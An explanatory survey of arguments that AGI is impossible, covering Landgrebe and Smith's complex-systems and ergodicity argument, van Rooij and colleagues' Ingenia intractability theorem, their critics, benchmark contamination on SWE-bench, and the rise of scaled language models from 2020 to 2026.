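The Stanford report of 2016 called a race of superhuman robots probably impossible but gave no reason. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have since offered one in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, revised 2025). They argue that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons", whatever kind of AI software people invent, and they don't expect machines to reach even the general intelligence of a crow. In October 2026 they defended the book against critics and against the rising test scores of AI systems. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called the book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

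### Two kinds of system

Landgrebe and Smith divide the world into logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in equations, and complex systems, whose behaviour they cannot. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a university's account of a seminar on their book, gives planetary motion and a combustion engine as examples of logic systems. The climate, the stock market, living things and the human mind are complex systems. People can model these only roughly or for a short time, which is why a weather forecast is detailed for the next few days and vague after that.

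*Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) sets out the book's seven marks of a complex system. The system's parts come and go, and they interact in different ways depending on what they are. Several physical forces act on it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. It is also non-ergodic, a term explained below.

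The main argument of the book runs as follows:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
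6. So nobody can emulate them, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith say they mostly use "impossible" in its mathematical sense. Their example is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Turing's work showed that no such program can exist, and better computers will not change this. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

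### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

The 2026 paper relies mainly on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. If one person throws a die a thousand times, the average will be close to 3.5, and so will the average if a thousand people throw a die once each. More exactly, a system is ergodic if its possible states do not split into separate regions that it has some chance of starting in and can never leave. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that the two averages then agree. If x is the starting state, T is the rule that moves the system on by one step, and f is the quantity being measured, then as n grows

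[f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(T<sup>n−1</sup>x)] / n → E[f]

where E[f] is the average of f over all the possible states, weighted by their probability.

For a process that is not ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05

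But a typical player wins about as often as they lose. One win and one loss multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with £100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150, while the typical player has 52p. A few huge fortunes account for the average, and only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with.

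The gamble shows that an average over a crowd can be a very poor guide to what will happen to one person, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. Two multipliers and a fair coin describe this one completely, and a computer can simulate it with a few lines of code. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but write that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack recurring patterns. Their conclusion therefore depends mainly on the lack of patterns, since non-ergodicity is not enough to support it. But human behaviour and language have many recurring patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models can produce mostly correct syntax, even if they think the models lack some of its basic principles.

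### From the gamble to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith carry the argument over to machine learning by looking at what training does. A machine-learning system f gives an answer f(x) to each example x, and training reduces its average error over n examples whose right answers y are known:

average training error = [ℓ(f(x<sub>1</sub>), y<sub>1</sub>) + … + ℓ(f(x<sub>n</sub>), y<sub>n</sub>)] / n

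Here ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. The system's users care about its expected error on later cases. In statistical theory, the training error is a good guide to this if there are enough examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. But people and their surroundings keep changing. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the two distributions will always differ, so good results in training guarantee nothing about later use.

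Safety researchers would agree that the guarantee is missing. They call this problem distributional shift, and the cleaning robot that moved from offices to a factory is an example. However, a system may still work without a guarantee. Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If one case in ten is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. If six in ten are unfamiliar, it is 24.4%. The damage depends on how often new kinds of case come up and how much of what the system learned still applies to them. People have to measure both, since neither follows from a theorem about ergodicity.

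Non-ergodicity also doesn't imply a shift in distribution. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, but the coin never changes, so a program that learned the odds in the early rounds could use them in all the later ones. A shift doesn't require non-ergodicity either, since the cleaning robot would face one even if the office and the factory were both ergodic.

### Could a computer simulate the physics of a brain?

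One reply to the book relies on what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. His principle goes well beyond the Church-Turing thesis, which concerns only what a person can calculate by rote. An ordinary Turing machine cannot simulate quantum systems perfectly in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader, cites the principle as a reason to think the question of machine intelligence is still open.

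Applied to the mind, the argument is short. The brain is a finite physical system and physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the state ψ of an isolated system after time t is

ψ(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup> ψ(0)

where H describes the energies and forces within the system and ħ is a constant of nature. By Deutsch's principle, a quantum computer could carry out this calculation as precisely as anyone liked, so no law stands in the way of simulating a brain.

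Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture and that physics has few exact models except of artificial or highly idealised situations. They add that the calculation requires H, the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all of this. They also say that an exact simulation of one brain would still not predict an open environment.

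The point about measurement is good, and it means that trying to copy anyone's brain particle by particle is hopeless. The point about prediction is weak, because real brains don't predict their environment exactly either. A simulated brain would be an AGI if it coped with its environment as well as the original does.

Their reply also weakens the book's main claim. They write, "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known," and describe the obstacle as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. The halting problem, by contrast, remains unsolvable however much anyone knows about the programs. If a computer could run a mind once somebody had the right model, then AGI is not mathematically impossible, and the dispute is about what people can find out or build.

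### What a neural network can represent

Another reply relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and a group led by Kurt Hornik proved in 1989. It concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output, which calculate

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Training sets the numbers in A, b and C. The function σ is fixed and can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial. By the theorem, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error ε, a large enough network of this kind stays within ε of f over the whole range. Roughly speaking, a few units can combine to make a small bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can follow any curve. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what they do, some network can approximate it to within any margin of error.

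Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem proves that such a network exists, not that training on a limited number of examples will find it. They are right, so the theorem does not establish that AGI is achievable. They also object that a mind has no stable function to approximate, because its behaviour keeps changing with its circumstances. This is less convincing, since the circumstances can be part of the input. A language model takes in the whole conversation so far, so it can answer the same question differently at different points even though its function stays the same.

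### "Cannot" or "cannot yet"

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) is the most thorough reply to the book. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university in Buffalo, separates two claims. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is that no such method can exist. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot but give evidence only for the Epistemic one. They offer no proof about models of the mind comparable to the one for the halting problem, which assumes that a program can solve the problem and derives a contradiction.

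Landgrebe and Smith allow that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that modelling a mind would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had concluded that it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. The long failure to find a full theory of turbulence, which Landgrebe and Smith consider one of the simplest complex systems, supports their argument better than the opinion of two physicists, but it is evidence of difficulty rather than impossibility. People also built steam engines, another of Landgrebe and Smith's examples of a complex system, without being able to analyse them fully.

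Rapaport also thinks the book asks too much of a model. He quotes a passage about self-driving cars in which Landgrebe and Smith say that people need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't provide that reliability, and Rapaport suggests that a self-driving car only has to have fewer serious accidents than they do. He argues that every model has to leave things out, because a creature that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

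Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. They ask for a model that is "adequate" and "synoptic", which Simon takes to mean that its predictions are accurate enough for the task. That is a fair standard, but it removes most of what made the argument look mathematical. The accuracy needed differs between driving a car, treating a patient and telling a joke, and testing a machine is the way to find out whether it is good enough.

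The argument has already been tested on conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, that no program can therefore emulate it, and that AGI is impossible because it would have to. In their book, as quoted by Rapaport, they expected machines to fail by missing puns or by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Language models now explain puns and hold long conversations on almost any subject. In *Why machines do not understand*, a reply to another critic, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that machines can produce "only partial emulations" of the mind, just as a forecast partially emulates the weather. That may be true, but a partial emulation that can do the work of a person is an AGI by the usual definition.

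### Does an AGI have to be a model of a brain?

The claim that people can engineer AGI only by emulating the human brain is the easiest part of the argument to doubt. Rapaport distinguishes simulating someone's behaviour, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means also going through the same steps. For example, two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods. He says most AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to showing that no ladder is long enough to reach the moon while overlooking rockets.

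They have a partial answer. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), a press release, quotes Smith as saying that machine learning can outperform people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", but that this does not mean it can discover the rules of any activity in an open environment. Go programs fit this description. They beat the best players without a model of anybody's brain, but the board is small and the rules never change. An open environment is certainly harder, but that doesn't explain why a machine would have to be built like a brain to cope with it. The book's own definition of AGI even includes any AI that copes with the problems around us about as well as people do, whatever method it uses.

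Suppose all the same that somebody does want to copy the way a brain works. Simon asks whether they need a copy of one particular brain or a new example of the same type. Forecasters may be unable to say to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can build a model that behaves as hurricanes in general do. A one-line program shows the difference. Start with a number between 0 and 1 and keep applying the rule

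x → 4x(1 − x)

The result is chaotic. If two runs begin one millionth apart, the gap roughly doubles at each step, and after about 20 steps the runs no longer resemble each other. Nobody who knows the starting number to only six decimal places can predict the 30th value, yet anybody can produce a new run with the same general features. Uploading a particular person would require the accuracy needed to reproduce one exact run, but an AGI needs only the general features of a mind, because it doesn't have to copy a particular person.

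Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case if they mean only that brain emulation is much harder than its supporters think. The anonymous reviewer for Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them but still cannot model how the worm behaves. This is a serious problem for Chalmers's claim that people will be able to emulate a human brain "before long", though it matters less to anyone who wants to build AGI by other means.

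### How do people manage?

People also learn from a limited sample of experience and live among complex systems, so if learning from the past cannot prepare a machine for a changing world, it is hard to see how it prepares people. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

But the brain has had a lot of preparation, from hundreds of millions of years of evolution and then about two decades of growing up. People do sometimes respond brilliantly to a situation that neither they nor their ancestors ever met, but they also often fail. Simon makes this point with hurricanes and stock market crashes. People don't predict these well, so they cope only in the sense of getting by with rough and often mistaken models, and computer models of hurricanes are among the best tools they have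 for that. Landgrebe and Smith have therefore not found something that people can do and computers cannot, whether coping means predicting well or just getting by.

They could say that the brain manages because it is a complex system, whereas a computer is a logic system. Simon doubts that the distinction is so clear. In the Game of Life, a program in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few fixed rules, patterns appear that arguably have the properties of a complex system. Neural networks in training also have several of these properties. Their internal settings change constantly, and training can be chaotic or nearly so. Training is also non-ergodic, because a network often gets stuck in one region of possible settings and never explores the rest.

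In a passage quoted in the Astral Codex Ten review, the book says that anything a computer runs becomes "a process of the logic system which is the computer itself". This is true in the sense that each step follows a rule. But according to the book, each step in a brain also follows the laws of physics. If simple laws can produce a complex system in a brain, the argument needs to explain why simple rules cannot produce one in a machine, and calling the machine a logic system does not explain this.

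### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their 2026 paper that AI systems' scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, are unreliable. Many people take the rapid rise in these scores as evidence that general intelligence is on its way. But companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Landgrebe and Smith call this contamination, and cite a study in which some commercial models could guess the text of wrong options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice questions. They also invoke Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

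Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after an audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, which is 82 problems, or about a sixth of the 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the auditors picked problems that one of its models often failed, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set. Most of the flaws made the models look worse than they were. In one case the tests required a function name that was not in the instructions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

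OpenAI also found contamination, which was more damaging. It tested models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from what it remembered. So Landgrebe and Smith are right that scores on this benchmark no longer measured ability alone.

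They then point out that leading models scored only about 23% on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it was released, though they sensibly warn that its problems are also harder. That figure is out of date. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's public problems in eight months. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken, some because the tests reject good solutions and some because they accept incomplete ones. The 80.3% score is therefore not an exact measure of skill, but the benchmark is no longer proof that models fail when the questions are new.

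Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, since a faulty instrument doesn't show that the thing it was meant to measure is absent. They also concede that models still make progress on tests designed to resist contamination. But they predict that tests with truly new material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". There is already evidence against that prediction. AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so they cannot have memorised the proofs, and GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games without instructions. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics and games have fixed rules, as Smith said of Go. That would save their argument, but they would have to replace the claim that machines cannot handle anything new with the claim that machines cannot handle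 the open world.

### "Artificial Intelligence without Fear"

Landgrebe and Smith promise safety in their book's subtitle. They tell readers who worry about an immortal AI dictator to relax and, as Rapaport reports, think the great challenge will be finding new occupations for people whose work machines take over. But a machine might be dangerous without matching the human mind. Rapaport notes in passing that an AGI that missed a pun or mishandled an emergency "might still 'rule the world'".

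The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests reading the book as an argument against safe AI instead of against AI. People often build things they do not fully understand. If nobody can predict how a complex system will behave, intelligent machines may still be possible to build and "forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees". That would undermine the plan Yudkowsky and colleagues had in 2010 to guarantee what a machine would try to do, however it changed itself. "Forever" is too strong, for the same reason that "impossible" is too strong in the book. Engineers can sometimes prove one limited thing about a program, such as that it never writes to a certain file, without predicting anything else it will do. But people have more reason to worry about building a complex system if its behaviour is hard to predict. Simon thought the book was important but its conclusion unproved, and he ended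 his review by saying that he was still afraid.

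## The argument that a mind cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith think a mind is the wrong kind of system for a computer to run. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program would behave just as people do. They argue that nobody could find this program, or even a rough approximation to it, by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. They call their result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who attempts this. They conclude from it that creating human-level AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

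### NP-hardness

Suppose somebody has to divide 2,000 people into three teams so that no two people who have quarrelled are on the same team. A computer can check a proposed division in a moment, because there are only about two million pairs of people. Finding a division that works, or discovering that there isn't one, may be much harder. There are 3<sup>2000</sup>, or about 10<sup>954</sup>, ways to divide the people.

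Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n<sup>2</sup> or n<sup>3</sup>. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution, as in the team problem. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. The team problem is NP-hard, and so are many problems in scheduling and logic.

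Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. Bill Gasarch gives two reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), in a note he wrote about two years before posting it. Many people have looked for an efficient method and failed, and finding one would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. He finds the second reason more compelling, but "still not a proof".

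### Dr Ingenia's task

Ingenia learns from examples that pair a situation s with something a person did in it, b. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of the string that describes the situation. The examples come from a distribution 𝒟, which fixes how often each pair turns up. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the smaller set of behaviours that people might display in situation s. Van Rooij and colleagues define the problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, as follows. Given a whole number K and a way of drawing examples from 𝒟, find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

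Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If there are four possible behaviours and people would display only one of them, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Ingenia has to beat this by ε(n), but only with probability δ(n), because the examples might be unrepresentative. Both quantities can be tiny but must be non-negligible, meaning that for large n they stay above 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed d. If n is 100 and d is 2, 1/n<sup>d</sup> is one in 10,000. Ingenia would then succeed if one attempt in 10,000 produced a program that behaves acceptably 25.01% of the time.

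Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. The data contain no errors, a suitable program definitely exists, and Ingenia may use any training method, including those not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real one must be at least as hard.

### The proof

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string with a single bit, 0 or 1, is promised that one of two cases holds, and must determine which. Either some efficient program of at most a given length predicts the bit perfectly, or no efficient program within that length does better than a coin toss by more than a negligible amount.

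These cases look so different that telling them apart ought to be easy. But suppose that each bit comes from encrypting the string with a secret key. A short program that contains the key gets every bit right, yet to anyone without the key the bits look like coin tosses. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some efficient learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
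2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and feed its examples to M as if they were human behaviour, with 0 and 1 as the only possible behaviours.
3. Run M many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, M must sometimes produce a program that beats chance. Even if it does so in only 1% of runs, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. If no short program beats chance, M cannot produce one. So M would provide an efficient way to solve an NP-hard problem, which is thought to be impossible.

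Since M learns from random examples, this procedure can occasionally give the wrong answer. The contradiction therefore needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, states that some problems in NP cannot be solved by any efficient method that makes random choices and is usually right. Michael Guerzhoy, in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), describes both assumptions as widely believed but unproven.

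In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of m conditions, each involving three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, according to ETH, every method for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed c above zero. This was a claim about the worst case, as Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, points out. OpenAI's algorithm takes time

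(n + m)<sup>O(1)</sup> × 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

and Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives a method faster than ETH allowed. In both, the exponent grows more slowly than n. But the time bound still outgrows every fixed power of n, so neither result makes 3-SAT efficient to solve, and P versus NP remains open. The Ingenia theorem does not use ETH, so it survives.

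The refutation removes the usual grounds for saying that the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem must grow exponentially, since P ≠ NP implies only that it grows faster than any fixed power of the input size. The difference has no practical effect yet. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Still, researchers had relied on ETH since 1999, and its failure is a good reason to mention the theorem's unproved assumption.

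### One letter for two distributions

The proof shows that, if NP ⊄ BPP, no efficient learning method works for every distribution 𝒟 from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion, however, concerns one distribution, that of human behaviour. They write that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future.

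Guerzhoy disputes this step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepted for 2026 by the journal that published the theorem. He points out that 𝒟 stands for human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, but for an arbitrary distribution in the proof. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on the examples in a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Giving it the puzzle would then reveal nothing, and there would be no contradiction.

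Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Someone's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the images that people respond to have parts arranged in regular ways. If AI-by-Learning means learning from any distribution, then the proof works, but the problem is not specifically about people. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but cannot be learned efficiently from examples.

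Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out learning tasks that are known to be feasible. Every step of the proof stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the collection on which AlexNet succeeded in 2012. It would follow that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, though neural networks do it well. Because a defender could reply that the networks had somehow succeeded at an intractable task, Guerzhoy adds the example of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is certainly easy, since a program only has to average the pixels and find the dividing line, yet the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

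This objection shows that the proof fails as a proof about human behaviour. It does not show that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in most

The team problem shows how little NP-hardness may reveal about the cases that actually come up. Suppose that each pair of the 2,000 people has an even chance of having quarrelled, independently of the others. Take any four people. If all six pairs among them have quarrelled, they need four teams, so three are not enough. The probability of this is

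(1/2)<sup>6</sup> = 1/64

Now split the 2,000 people into 500 separate groups of four. The probability that none of the groups rules out three teams is

(63/64)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.0004

So a computer that checks 3,000 pairs can correctly answer "impossible" 99.96% of the time, without trying any of the 10<sup>954</sup> divisions. The problem is still NP-hard. If there were fewer quarrels, or if someone had arranged them to make the problem hard, this quick check might find nothing, and the computer might need a very long search.

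Guerzhoy's own example is 2-SAT, a version of the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves only two variables. The general problem is NP-hard, but 2-SAT is easy. The condition "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so a computer can work through the consequences of each choice. The NP-hardness of the general problem therefore doesn't show that a particular case is hard, because that case might be 2-SAT. Similarly, van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that the distribution of human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

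Practical computing relies heavily on this difference. Lance Fortnow predicted in 2009 that there would never be a singularity. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he writes that AI and other advances already provide most of the good things people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbreakable. Codes stay safe because their designers choose hard cases. Nobody designed human behaviour to be hard to learn, though this alone doesn't make it easy.

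### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks that anyone trying to repair the proof would first need a precise definition of human-like behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues describe 𝒟 in words, but a mathematical proof about human behaviour needs a mathematical description of it. They could argue that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary, but they would have to prove that too.

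Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that no efficient method can learn. People can follow a great many procedures, including ones for encrypting messages, and a learner who sees only the encrypted messages may be unable to predict the next one. But this would prove very little if the learner failed only because it lacked the key. People usually write down the steps when they carry out long procedures, and the data could include those steps. The procedures may also already exist as computer code that a machine can read. Anyone who uses this approach has to say which data the learner gets and why failing to learn from them would matter.

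The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. No method is best for every problem, but a method with the right bias can do very well on a particular kind of problem. Convolutional neural networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, detect the same small features in every part of an image, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere in them. Perhaps nobody will ever find a bias that suits human behaviour as well as this one suits photographs, but no one has proved this.

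These gaps undermine the claim that the real task is at least as hard as Ingenia's. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's task easier by supplying perfect data and setting a very low standard of success, but they also made it harder by requiring a method to cope with distributions that no group of people would ever produce.

Guerzhoy's *Taxonomizing* paper adds an argument from evolution that resembles Chalmers's. If producing creatures that use language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is suggestive, but intractability describes how the resources needed grow with problem size, and evolution on Earth is a single case. Evolution also did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Children partly do, and they manage with much less language than a language model reads, but in Guerzhoy's terms evolution has given them a very good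 inductive bias.

### Are present systems decoys?

Van Rooij and colleagues call present AI systems "decoys", meaning that they look like human minds without resembling them in any deep way. They reason that engineers built every existing system with an efficient procedure, or stopped a longer one early, so no existing system can have solved an intractable problem. They conclude that these systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, and will still be "wrong in exponentially many situations" after improvements.

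But a method that fails on some distributions can succeed on others, so the theorem does not imply that any particular system fails on human behaviour. The conclusion is also hard to believe. Language models learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in text that people wrote. They do far better than random guessing, which would almost never be right with tens of thousands of possibilities. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only a small part of human behaviour and that the computation required becomes infeasible only in more complex situations. However, the theorem does not specify how complex a situation has to be before that happens, so it cannot show that present systems have reached the limit or are near it.

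Van Rooij and colleagues have better evidence in studies where stricter tests revealed errors that people do not make. Those results count against the tested systems, whether or not the theorem is relevant. But they also tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". No result could count against their view if they treat every success as a sign of a bad test.

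Proponents of this argument are right to reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, since nobody has proved that training on more data must produce it, and Guerzhoy agrees. But a forecast that AGI is likely doesn't need such a proof.

### The 2026 restatement

In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the argument for psychologists, without softening it, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. They cite the 2024 theorem as having shown this and do not respond to Guerzhoy.

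The closest thing to an answer is that the proof allows only distributions from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, a point Guerzhoy attributes partly to van Rooij's posts on social media. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little. A computer can easily generate endless nonsense that no person would produce, or scrambled outputs from a cryptographic function, and the proof counts both as possible human behaviour.

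Much of the 2026 article does not depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against replacing the people in their experiments with AI systems, and against treating a system that predicts behaviour as an explanation of it. In its announcement of the article, Radboud University quotes their comparison with tide tables, which people used to predict tides long before they understood what caused them. Their warnings are sound even if AGI is possible, because a machine could do everything a person can without revealing how people do it.

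The comparison also suggests a limit to the theorem that would remain even if someone repaired the proof. An AGI would have to match people's abilities but wouldn't have to make the same choices, whereas Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a person might do. A chess program that finds a winning move no human would consider fails by that standard, even though it has played better chess.

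Even if present systems were decoys, they could still do serious harm in unfamiliar situations after people had come to trust them in familiar ones.

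## 2020 to 2026: general-purpose systems and the retreat of "never"

While Landgrebe, Smith, van Rooij and others were arguing that nobody could model a mind or learn one from data, AI companies were training single programs to do many kinds of work. AlexNet could only label photographs, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions, write verse and produce simple computer code. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet when a user described a new task or gave a few examples, the model could often do it correctly with no further training.

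Size mattered a great deal. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how a model's average error in predicting text, L, depended on N, the number of values that training adjusts. When neither data nor computing time ran short, they found that

L(N) = (N<sub>c</sub> / N)<sup>0.076</sup>

where N<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Making a model ten times larger multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or about 0.84, and the next tenfold increase cuts it by the same proportion again. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable values, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 had the year before.

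The formula gave companies a reason to pay for larger models, but nobody could use it to predict which abilities a lower error would bring. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, quotes a 2019 essay in which Alexander made a good guess. GPT-2 could not count past five without mistakes, but Alexander expected a very similar program with a thousand times the data and computing power to learn to add. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to try ChatGPT before its release in November 2022 and did not expect the public to like it so much.

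From about 2024, companies also trained models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Much of the current dispute about AGI is about how far this method can go.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s and had built AlexNet with two of his students. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

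In interviews that spring, Hinton said that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person. He had long assumed that networks would improve as they became more like brains. He now suspected that their learning method was better than the brain's.

He was also struck by how easily digital machines share what they learn. Suppose that n copies of a model each study different material, and that copy i works out a change g<sub>i</sub> to the model's connection strengths, w. Every copy can then apply the average change,

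w → w − η(g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>n</sub>) / n

where η sets the size of the step. All of them benefit from what each one read, whereas people have to talk, write or demonstrate.

The point about sharing is hard to dispute, since companies already train models this way. The comparison with brains is weaker, because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It stored a lot of knowledge in few connections, but it didn't learn quickly. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn better.

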